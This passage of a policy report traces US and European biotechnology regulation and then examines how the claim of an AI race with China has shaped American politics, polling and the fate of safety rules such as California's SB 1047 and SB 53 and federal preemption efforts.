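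In 2000 the Clinton administration announced that it would make consultation compulsory. According to BioCentury's *Abandoning a principle* (2000), companies supported the change because it might raise public confidence at little cost and would help stop Congress from passing something stricter. The FDA proposed the rule in January 2001 but never finalized it.

### What the old laws missed

Using old laws made some products too easy to sell and others too hard, because how strictly a product was regulated depended less on its risk than on whether it happened to fit an old legal category.

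| Product | Legal category | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn grass that survives weedkiller, made with a gene gun and no pest DNA | Plant pest | The USDA decided in 2011 that it had no authority to review the grass |
| Mushroom that browns slowly, made by deleting bits of its own DNA | Plant pest | The USDA decided in 2016 that the mushroom needed no permit |
| Aquarium fish that glow | Animal drug | The FDA chose not to regulate them in 2003 |
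| Salmon that grow faster | Animal drug | The FDA approved them in 2015, after about 20 years |

The lawn grass is the clearest failure of the principle. Grass pollen travels far, and a weed that resists weedkiller is the same nuisance whichever tool inserted the gene. If the company had used the tumour-causing bacterium, the USDA would have reviewed the grass.

Critics on the other side also have a point. The Cato Institute's *Stunted Harvest* criticizes the FDA's decision to put engineered animals through the demanding approval process used for drugs. Farmed salmon can escape and breed, which justifies careful review, but a drug safety law was a strange way to provide it.

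In 2020 the USDA replaced its test with one based more on a plant's traits, but the agency also exempted many gene-edited plants. A federal judge in California struck down the new rule in December 2024, which restored the old test.

### Europe regulates the process

The European Community chose the opposite rule in April 1990. One directive covered work in laboratories and factories, and another covered the release and sale of engineered organisms. The second applied to any organism whose genes had been altered in a way that does not occur in nature, whatever its use. Developers had to assess the environmental risk and get consent before a field trial or sale. One country's regulator examined each application to sell, and if another country's regulator objected, the decision moved to the European level.

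Competitiveness influenced this choice too. Denmark and West Germany were writing their own laws, and common rules would keep a single market open. But European industry soon complained, and in a 1993 strategy paper on growth and jobs, the European Commission acknowledged that scientists and companies thought the directives were hurting Europe's competitiveness.

A rule based on how a product is made also has gaps. The 1990 directive exempted plants that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals, which change many genes at random, because farmers had long grown them. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer gene-editing methods, even though they can make much smaller changes.

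The system broke down for political reasons. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Genetically engineered soybeans from the United States began arriving that autumn. In early 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize over the objections of most member states. From October 1998 the Community approved no new engineered crops, and the following June several governments declared that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing them.

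The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about Europe's halt in approving engineered crops. A panel ruled in September 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that bans by six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether engineered crops are safe or whether Europe was entitled to require approval before sale. The ruling therefore limited how long Europe could delay decisions under its safety law but left the law itself in place. Europe had already begun approving imports again in 2004. Few crops got permission for planting, and in 2015 the European Union let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety.

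### Which path did better

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found no sound evidence that eating genetically engineered crops is riskier than eating conventional ones. It also compared long-term health records from North America, where people had eaten these crops since the 1990s, with those from western Europe, where people had eaten far fewer. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity or kidney disease that the crops could explain.

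This supports the American judgement about the first generation of crops, but it says much less about the American rules. If the products were safe, a strict system and a loose one would give the same health results, and the comparison can't show which would have caught a dangerous crop. (National statistics could also miss a rare allergy.)

The nearest thing to a test was StarLink, an insect-resistant maize. In 1998 the EPA allowed it only for animal feed and industrial use, because its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion and might cause allergies. The restriction failed in the grain silos, where StarLink mixed with maize meant for food. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups, not regulators, found it in taco shells, and companies recalled about 300 products. Government scientists later examined people who had reported reactions and found no sign of allergy to the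 protein.

Strict rules did not win public trust in Europe, where the BSE scandal had discredited officials before most people had heard of the 1990 directives. Americans accepted genetically engineered crops at first, partly because food labels didn't mention them. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, but food companies persuaded Congress to replace it with a milder national one in 2016. In 2018, 49 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that engineered foods were worse for health than other foods. People on both continents readily accept engineered insulin, so they seem to care about who benefits as well as how regulators work.

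American industry clearly did better in seeds. More than 90 percent of American maize, soybeans and cotton now comes from engineered varieties, while the European Union grows a single engineered maize, mostly in Spain. The German company BASF moved its plant-biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012, citing the lack of acceptance in Europe. But American farmers lost most of their European maize sales, worth about $300 million a year by their own estimate. The National Academies committee also found no sign that engineering had made American crop yields grow faster. These results fit Krugman's distinction between a country's market share and its living standards.

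The United States was already ahead before the 1986 decision, with more venture capital and research money, so the decision cannot be credited for the American lead either. Europe's halt resulted from a food scandal and the votes of particular governments, not directly from the 1990 law, under which several crops had been approved.

### Biotechnology as a national security issue

China has now replaced Japan and Europe as the main rival in American arguments about biotechnology. Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in a defence bill, and the commission published its main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025. One section is titled "The United States Must Win the Biotechnology Race". BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* reported that the commission warned China could take the lead within three years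 and proposed a strategy with two tracks: "make America innovate faster, and slow China down".

For the first track, the commission wants simpler routes to market. It argued in a January 2026 paper that American regulation is slow because it rests on laws older than biotechnology, while China and other countries let developers move faster, according to the National Law Review's *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options to Modernize Oversight of Biotechnology Products* (2026). Officials had chosen those same laws forty years earlier partly to help a young industry, so competitiveness has been used as an argument both for and against relying on them.

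The commission has a good case that the patchwork wastes time, as the salmon example shows. But faster approval also requires reviewers, and the BioCentury article noted that the Trump administration had pushed a quarter of the FDA's staff out of government.

The second track began with the BIOSECURE Act, a bill whose 2024 version named five companies, including the gene-sequencing company BGI and the drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec. It failed that year, but a revised version became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The law bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and from contracting with firms that use such equipment or services in the contracted work. Congress had imposed similar restrictions on Huawei. The law relies on a Pentagon list and further government designations instead of naming companies, and it allows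 many existing contracts to continue for up to five years. Lawmakers fear that China's government could obtain Americans' genetic data. BGI says it is privately owned and has no access to such data.

In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to screen or prohibit some American investment in Chinese biotechnology, including companies that develop ordinary drugs. It acknowledged that restrictions could damage security by harming public health or American companies (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*). John Crowley, who heads the industry's main trade association, agreed that biotechnology is strategic but warned, "We cannot restrict our way to success." The next week the government blocked imports from BGI and two affiliates because of alleged links to forced labour in Xinjiang, which the company denies (Tang, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies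 over forced labor allegations*). The import ban relied on labour law, but a competitor or a security official might also have wanted it.

Security arguments have also led to tighter rules for American scientists. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more infectious or deadly, in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. He paused funding for such work in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. The NIH then halted dozens of pathogen studies, some on tuberculosis. Berg worried about this part of biotechnology in 1974, and the federal government still controls it mainly through research grants. Trump also asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding, and for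 a new law if existing powers fell short.

The same order told officials to replace the 2024 rules on made-to-order DNA, which required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that check customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is also a defence against the misuse of AI, since a model's advice on building a virus is of little use to someone who cannot get the DNA. The White House missed its 90-day deadline for the replacement, which left the status of the older requirement uncertain.

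## Who says AI is a race, and who believes it

Americans began to call AI a race with China while the United States was still ahead, whereas American chipmakers had asked Congress for help in the 1980s after Japanese firms overtook them. In 2017 the United States had 42 percent of the world's AI companies and China had 23 percent, according to figures in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 survey report. That July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, alarmed Americans by publishing the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer recounts that a sponsored article in The Atlantic, by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, soon described the contest as at least as important as the space race.

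In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of the site's users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kind of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg answered that companies should get special consent for features such as face recognition, but that Americans still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, treats this as a warning against consent rules, which is a little unfair because he had just accepted one. His notes are better evidence that he used China as an argument against regulation. An Associated Press photographer captured a page with the points that American technology companies are a "key asset for America" and that breaking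 up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg had prepared the China argument for a question about monopoly, which had little to do with AI.

Later that year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the same defence act that barred Huawei from federal contracts. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other members were technology executives, security professionals and academics, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission claimed that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. It called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on sales of chipmaking equipment.

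The commission was less hawkish than its reputation. The report's introductory letter says that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China", but also that countries should race together towards discoveries such as vaccines. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* reported that the commission opposed cutting off all research and trade with China. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and the commission's director continued its work through a privately funded body, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

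In 2021 and 2022 American policy-makers worried about anyone misusing advanced AI. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, their concern then narrowed to China, an authoritarian state that they feared might misuse AI or be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. In January 2025 the news site Axios reported that Biden's senior officials had privately told it that every move aimed to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

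Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most dramatic case for this idea in June 2024. His essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage, that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognise this, and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. In securitization theory's terms, the essay names an existential threat, a referent object (the thing to be protected) and an emergency response, though Aschenbrenner had no official power to order one. He then started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence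 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the White House asked for ideas for a new AI strategy in 2025, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

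The White House published its AI Action Plan that July, and the first line describes the country as racing for "global dominance" in AI. Eight years after the Chinese plan, the claim had become American policy. By then its meaning had also changed. Aschenbrenner and many of Biden's advisers thought of a race to AGI, after which the winner would dominate. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. People who disagreed about what winning meant could all still say that the United States had to win.

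### Companies with something to gain

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes how technology companies and investors used the story of an AI race to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One co-author summarised the research in *Transformer*.

Defence contractors are the simplest case of companies that can profit from describing AI as a race. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The data-analysis company Palantir also pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in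 2024. Wang told the president that "America Must Win the AI War" in a full-page newspaper advertisement he bought the day after Trump's second inauguration.

Other companies wanted to avoid regulation. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that antitrust bills before the House would endanger national security. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies, according to the AI Now Institute. In August 2025 a founder of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign fund that raised over $100 million to support sympathetic candidates. The fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Zuckerberg was still making this argument in August 2026, calling for steps that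 "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines Congress's first discussions of rules for modern AI, in six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Here, too, most participants came from the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI made other ways of governing it look anything from "infeasible to anti-American". That is one critical researcher's interpretation, but the list of witnesses is public.

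None of this proves that the race claim is false or that those who make it are insincere. If Aschenbrenner believes his own essay, we would expect him to buy shares in power companies. In the dispute over chip exports, companies that all talked about winning asked for opposite policies, so the race claim alone can't explain their positions.

The critics have backers as well. The main funder of Transformer, a publication that criticises the strategists of the race, is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded those strategists, paying for work at CSET and RAND, two think tanks that appear to have influenced Biden's chip controls.

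### The case for believing it

China's progress in AI is real. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls China the main US competitor in AI, with government support, leading technology firms, a large scientific workforce, plenty of data and a huge home market. In 2021 NSCAI already considered China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. In January 2025, despite more than two years of US restrictions on China's chip supply, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to alarm Washington. DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores. The government-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI.

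People who believe AI is a race must also explain why second place would be so bad, because Krugman's argument implies that a country can live well with other people's inventions. They can answer that AI may speed up AI research itself. Programs that write better programs could produce an "intelligence explosion", in which the leader's advantage grows instead of shrinking as rivals copy it. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously and cite analysts who fear that a much more capable AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a working missile shield. Believers can then point to the Chinese government's surveillance of its own citizens and ask what it would do with that much power over others.

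Every step in this argument is uncertain. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligent AI, and other analysts expect spies to steal any advantage quickly. But believers can argue that even a small chance justifies a large effort if the independence of democratic countries is at stake.

Rendall and colleagues accept much of this but still oppose racing. At most one country can win, and it might be China. A race could also tempt governments to let machines make nuclear decisions and to skimp on the safety work that keeps AI under human control. The low-probability argument also counts against racing, since even a small chance of losing control of AI altogether would justify a large effort to prevent it. The case for racing therefore depends on which danger is more likely and which one racing makes worse.

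### What Chinese policy says it wants

Published evidence suggests that China's government is not trying to reach AGI first, contrary to the strong version of the race claim. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through the economy and help with problems such as an ageing population. The March 2026 five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests that officials see it more as a tool for industry than as a single decisive weapon.

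Official documents are weak evidence about secret intentions, because a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would publish the same bland sentences. Its actions are harder to disguise. China has made no concerted effort to gather its computing power in one place, as a state programme to build AGI in the American style would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu AI say they want to build AGI, but they have much smaller budgets than American companies. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and expect it to need a body that can act in the physical world.

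Part of the difference may come from China's shortage of advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits a country with strong factories, plenty of specialised data and few advanced chips. China's government might have other aims if it had more chips, but the evidence only describes its aims under American export controls.

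*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the story of a race for global dominance largely a fiction, because the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. A review by He and Heeks collects similar objections to talk of an "AI cold war", including that it exaggerates what China can do and encourages the military build-up it warns about. Aschenbrenner's version is difficult to test against such objections because he wrote that the Party *would* wake up to AGI, which is consistent with China racing now or not. But if the race hasn't started, American talk of dominance could help to start it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan, and she heard a Chinese conference participant say that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.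 That is only one remark, but it describes the effect one would expect.

Chinese companies also operate under rules, though American lobbyists sometimes imply otherwise. The AI Now Institute points to China's growing body of data-protection law and to fines on Alibaba and Tencent under its competition law. But officials in Beijing feel some of the same pressure as Americans. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar, though not identical, habit there of sacrificing regulation.

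The public record therefore supports the claim that the two countries compete over technology, markets and military uses of AI, but not that both governments are racing toward the same goal. A legislator who hears "race" may not notice which claim the speaker has proved.

### Measuring the language of threat

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how official documents and news coverage describe AI. They collected 25 texts from the American government, scientific and technical organisations, CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted how often each code appeared in a document and which codes appeared together.

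The paper's clearest comparison is between Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The percentages are shares of all codes in each document.

| Code | Biden's order (2023) | NSCAI report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's 2019 interim report, which is less well known than its 2021 final report, also mentions China 696 times. Across the collection, passages about regulation overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" only once, while passages about militarization overlapped with "adversary" 18 times. In most texts by scientists, the danger was to humanity, but Aschenbrenner's essay was one of the exceptions.

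The comparison fits the idea that officials talk about AI in two different ways, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. An executive order gives instructions to agencies, so it will naturally contain a lot about regulation, and Congress set up the commission to advise on national security. A guide to military AI in the same collection scored 43.7 percent on militarization, four times as high as the commission, though it comes from the Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral background papers for members of both parties. The code evidently measures what a document is about, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean that its writers want an arms race.

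The researchers looked for government documents that dealt with AI as a matter of security or risk, so they can't tell how common such language is in government as a whole. They do not report whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes. Threatening language was more common in documents from Trump's first term than from Biden's, but they call this inconclusive because they had few texts to compare. Counting words in 25 documents also doesn't measure whether they persuaded anyone, a question on which securitization theory depends.

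### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a representative survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. Respondents rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent answered 10, and 72 percent answered 6 or higher. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or higher.

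RAND found that people who said they knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, even after it controlled for sex, education and age. But they were no more worried about Chinese leadership than other people were. RAND concludes that the worry comes more from feelings about China in general than from fears about AI. It also observes that many Americans use Chinese technology, with a third of adults reporting that they use TikTok.

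A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults, from 22 to 28 June, how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat and 22 percent said not too or not at all. Pew's 43 percent isn't directly comparable with RAND's 72 percent, because Pew used words for its answer options and RAND used numbers. Adding Pew's "somewhat" group brings its total to 77 percent.

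In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over thought leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. The figures were 54 percent for Republicans and 34 percent for Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party. Only 12 percent of all respondents thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure. This impression may help politicians who warn of falling behind, and it predates Pew's survey. In GovAI's survey, conducted when the United States led on most measures, 52 percent rated China's AI research above average or best in the world, and 46 percent said the same of America's.

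Neither RAND nor Pew asked what people would give up for leadership in AI, but Change Research, a polling company, did. It surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even if that might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz's summary gives no percentages for this question, so it does not show how large the majority was. In the company's February survey of 1,741 voters, 70 percent expected AI to change their lives within five years, and more of them expected the change to be bad than good (43 percent to 25). In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities supported stricter rules at the expense of competitiveness and also supported slowing China's development of AI.

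An older poll gave a similar result with more loaded questions. In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development of AI, surveyed 1,040 Americans. According to TIME, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording favored the careful option, since few people want to sound careless. Pollsters also told respondents that this approach would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave voters worried about national security a reason to choose it. On another question, 50 percent wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, while 23 percent wanted to outpace China as fast as possible. That cautious option depends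 on the United States being ahead. The poll also found that 63 percent wanted to ban exports of powerful models to possible adversaries such as China.

### Why majorities can want both

People can rate two things as important without believing that they conflict. In GovAI's experiment, published in 2019, respondents considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened an arms race. The other was that it should work with China to avoid that race, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Each statement included a downside, but respondents did not have to choose between them.

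The experiment also tested whether messages changed respondents' views. Some respondents first read a short article in which a security official urged the country to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning by Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third group read a similar warning by Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. A control group read no article. Only Musk's warning clearly changed views, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Hawking's article made nearly the same point without the same effect, so the result may be partly due to the messenger or to chance.

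The patriotic message made little difference, but everyone in the study, including the control group, had already read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of an article about the race on people who had already been told of one. To find out whether the claim itself persuades people, researchers would have to withhold it from some respondents.

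Conjoint experiments are another way to find out what people value. Researchers show people pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random and ask which one they prefer, to measure how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, relied on government or on companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

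People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, about four times the gap on either of the other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the effect was too weak to rule out chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and the public in the other five countries preferred international rules.

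None of the invented proposals mentioned China or any other rival, so the experiment shows that Americans prefer safety to innovation when nobody tells them that a rival may win. The Change Research polls include that possibility but not its consequences. People who agree to risk "the lead" may picture a chatbot arriving a few weeks late, or may be among the many who think China is already ahead. No poll described here included information about how long a test would take, how much harm it might prevent or what China could do in the meantime. Those facts might move voters in either direction.

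Polls find support for national leadership in AI when their questions leave out the trade-offs, and support for rules when they mention the danger, so politicians can accurately quote whichever survey suits them. Taken together, the polls suggest that the public accepts leadership as a goal but has not accepted that safety rules must give way to it.

People with more power than most voters may weigh safety and innovation differently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds the fear of losing the race in both parties. It quotes Maria Cantwell, who later called for compulsory tests of the most powerful models, telling a Senate hearing in May 2025 that "we want to win against China". At the same hearing Ted Cruz said that America had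 to beat China. In September he argued that this should come before regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Both senators accept that there is a race, but they disagree about how much a testing rule would slow American companies and whether the delay would matter.

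## How the race argument stops, delays or moves AI safety rules

Much of the race argument's effect on a safety rule comes before anyone votes. Supporters may have to prove that the rule won't help China, or the decision may pass to someone else. A government may accept a promise in place of the rule, and opponents may attack the rule's supporters instead of their reasons. All four happened in American AI policy between 2024 and 2026, though several laws still passed.

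### Proving that a rule won't help China

Supporters of an ordinary safety rule have to show that a harm is likely and serious enough to justify the cost of preventing it. When opponents make the race argument, they point out that Chinese developers won't have to obey the rule, and supporters must also show that it won't make the country lose its lead. Nobody can show this, because it depends on what companies in two countries will do years from now. A legislator who is unsure may decide it is safer to wait, so the rule can fail even if nobody disputes the danger.

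The best-known campaign of this kind was against California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report incidents. The state attorney general could have sued a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. Senator Wiener dropped a proposed new agency and the criminal penalties as concessions that August, and the bill passed both houses easily.

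Much of the campaign against SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, rested on arguments unrelated to China. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and people who build on freely shared models. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". OpenAI did appeal to the national interest. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and that AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and security that Washington, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the bill's loudest opponents, had made the argument more starkly in 2023, when he wrote that the scariest risk of AI was China winning global dominance.

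Wiener replied that Kwon's letter didn't criticise any provision of the bill. He also thought the warning about companies leaving made no sense, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. The industry was also divided. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it.

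In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He worried that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That is a competitiveness argument, but it brings to mind competition with states such as Texas and New York rather than with China, which the message doesn't mention.

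Newsom's main stated reason for the 2024 veto looks weaker in hindsight, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also defines the models it covers by the amount of computing used to train them. The duties on developers changed much more than that definition. SB 53 has no audit or shutdown requirement, and it relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation instead of lawsuits over catastrophes. By then Newsom had also received a report from the expert group he had asked for, so he may have been better informed. But the cost to California's own industry probably mattered more in 2024 than his veto message suggests. The race with China was a good talking point for opponents, but there is no evidence that it decided the veto.

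### Moving the decision to Washington

Opponents of state regulation can use the race argument without criticising any particular rule. They argue that if AI is a contest between nations, state legislatures should not regulate it. The argument has some merit, because companies release the same model in all fifty states and only the federal government has the classified information needed to judge some of the dangers. If authority moves to the federal government, whether safety rules remain depends on what it puts in place of the state laws.

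In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, so a state could keep regulating if it gave up the money. He and other supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

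The Senate struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) recounts that the next attempt to pass it, in a defence spending bill, did even worse. The Senate vote is weaker evidence against the race argument than it appears, because Cruz himself voted to strike the provision after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee fell apart the night before. Blackburn wanted to protect her state's laws on children's safety and on copying musicians' voices, and many Republican governors had objected to losing their own laws. These politicians could believe in the race and still refuse to give up state power for it.

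After Congress declined to pass a law overriding state AI laws, President Trump tried to override them by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025 described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that winning required freedom from cumbersome regulation. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the order's effect on those laws depended on what the agencies could persuade courts to accept.

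According to IAPP's *Can the FTC Preempt State AI Laws*, the order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to consult David Sacks and write a policy statement on state laws that require "deceptive conduct" by AI models. The theory is that if a state forbids discriminatory results and a developer changes its model's truthful answers to comply, the state has forced the company to deceive its customers. Federal law forbids deception, so it would override the state law.

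This theory has obvious gaps. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* points out that the order's only example was Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which had not yet taken effect. A formal FTC rule would need several rounds of notices, comments and hearings, which could take years. When the commission proposed its policy statement in 2026, commentators disagreed on how far it went. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) suggests that companies might use it against state laws but warns that no court has tested the idea, while Tech Policy Press found no serious argument for preemption in it.

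The deception theory is also weak against safety laws. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and report incidents, neither of which changes the model's answers. For laws of that kind, the order instead asked the Commerce Department to look for compulsory disclosures that might violate the First Amendment. The clearest legal action so far is against Colorado's discrimination law, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

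On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan made a more serious offer in the House, publishing a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) adds that the draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law.

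Obernolte used the usual competitiveness language, promising a framework that "ensures the United States continues to lead the world in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). But audits every six months would be a heavier duty than anything in SB 53, so the race argument can accompany a stricter rule for the biggest companies. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, unions and consumer groups opposed it, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate negotiations over a "duty of care", which stalled that September, involved a similar bargain.

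The 2025 moratorium would have taken decisions about AI safety rules away from the states without giving them to anyone else. The 2026 drafts would give those decisions to Congress, which has not yet reached agreement. If Congress passed the three-year freeze and later weakened the audits, the states could not respond until the freeze ended.

### The order that Trump postponed

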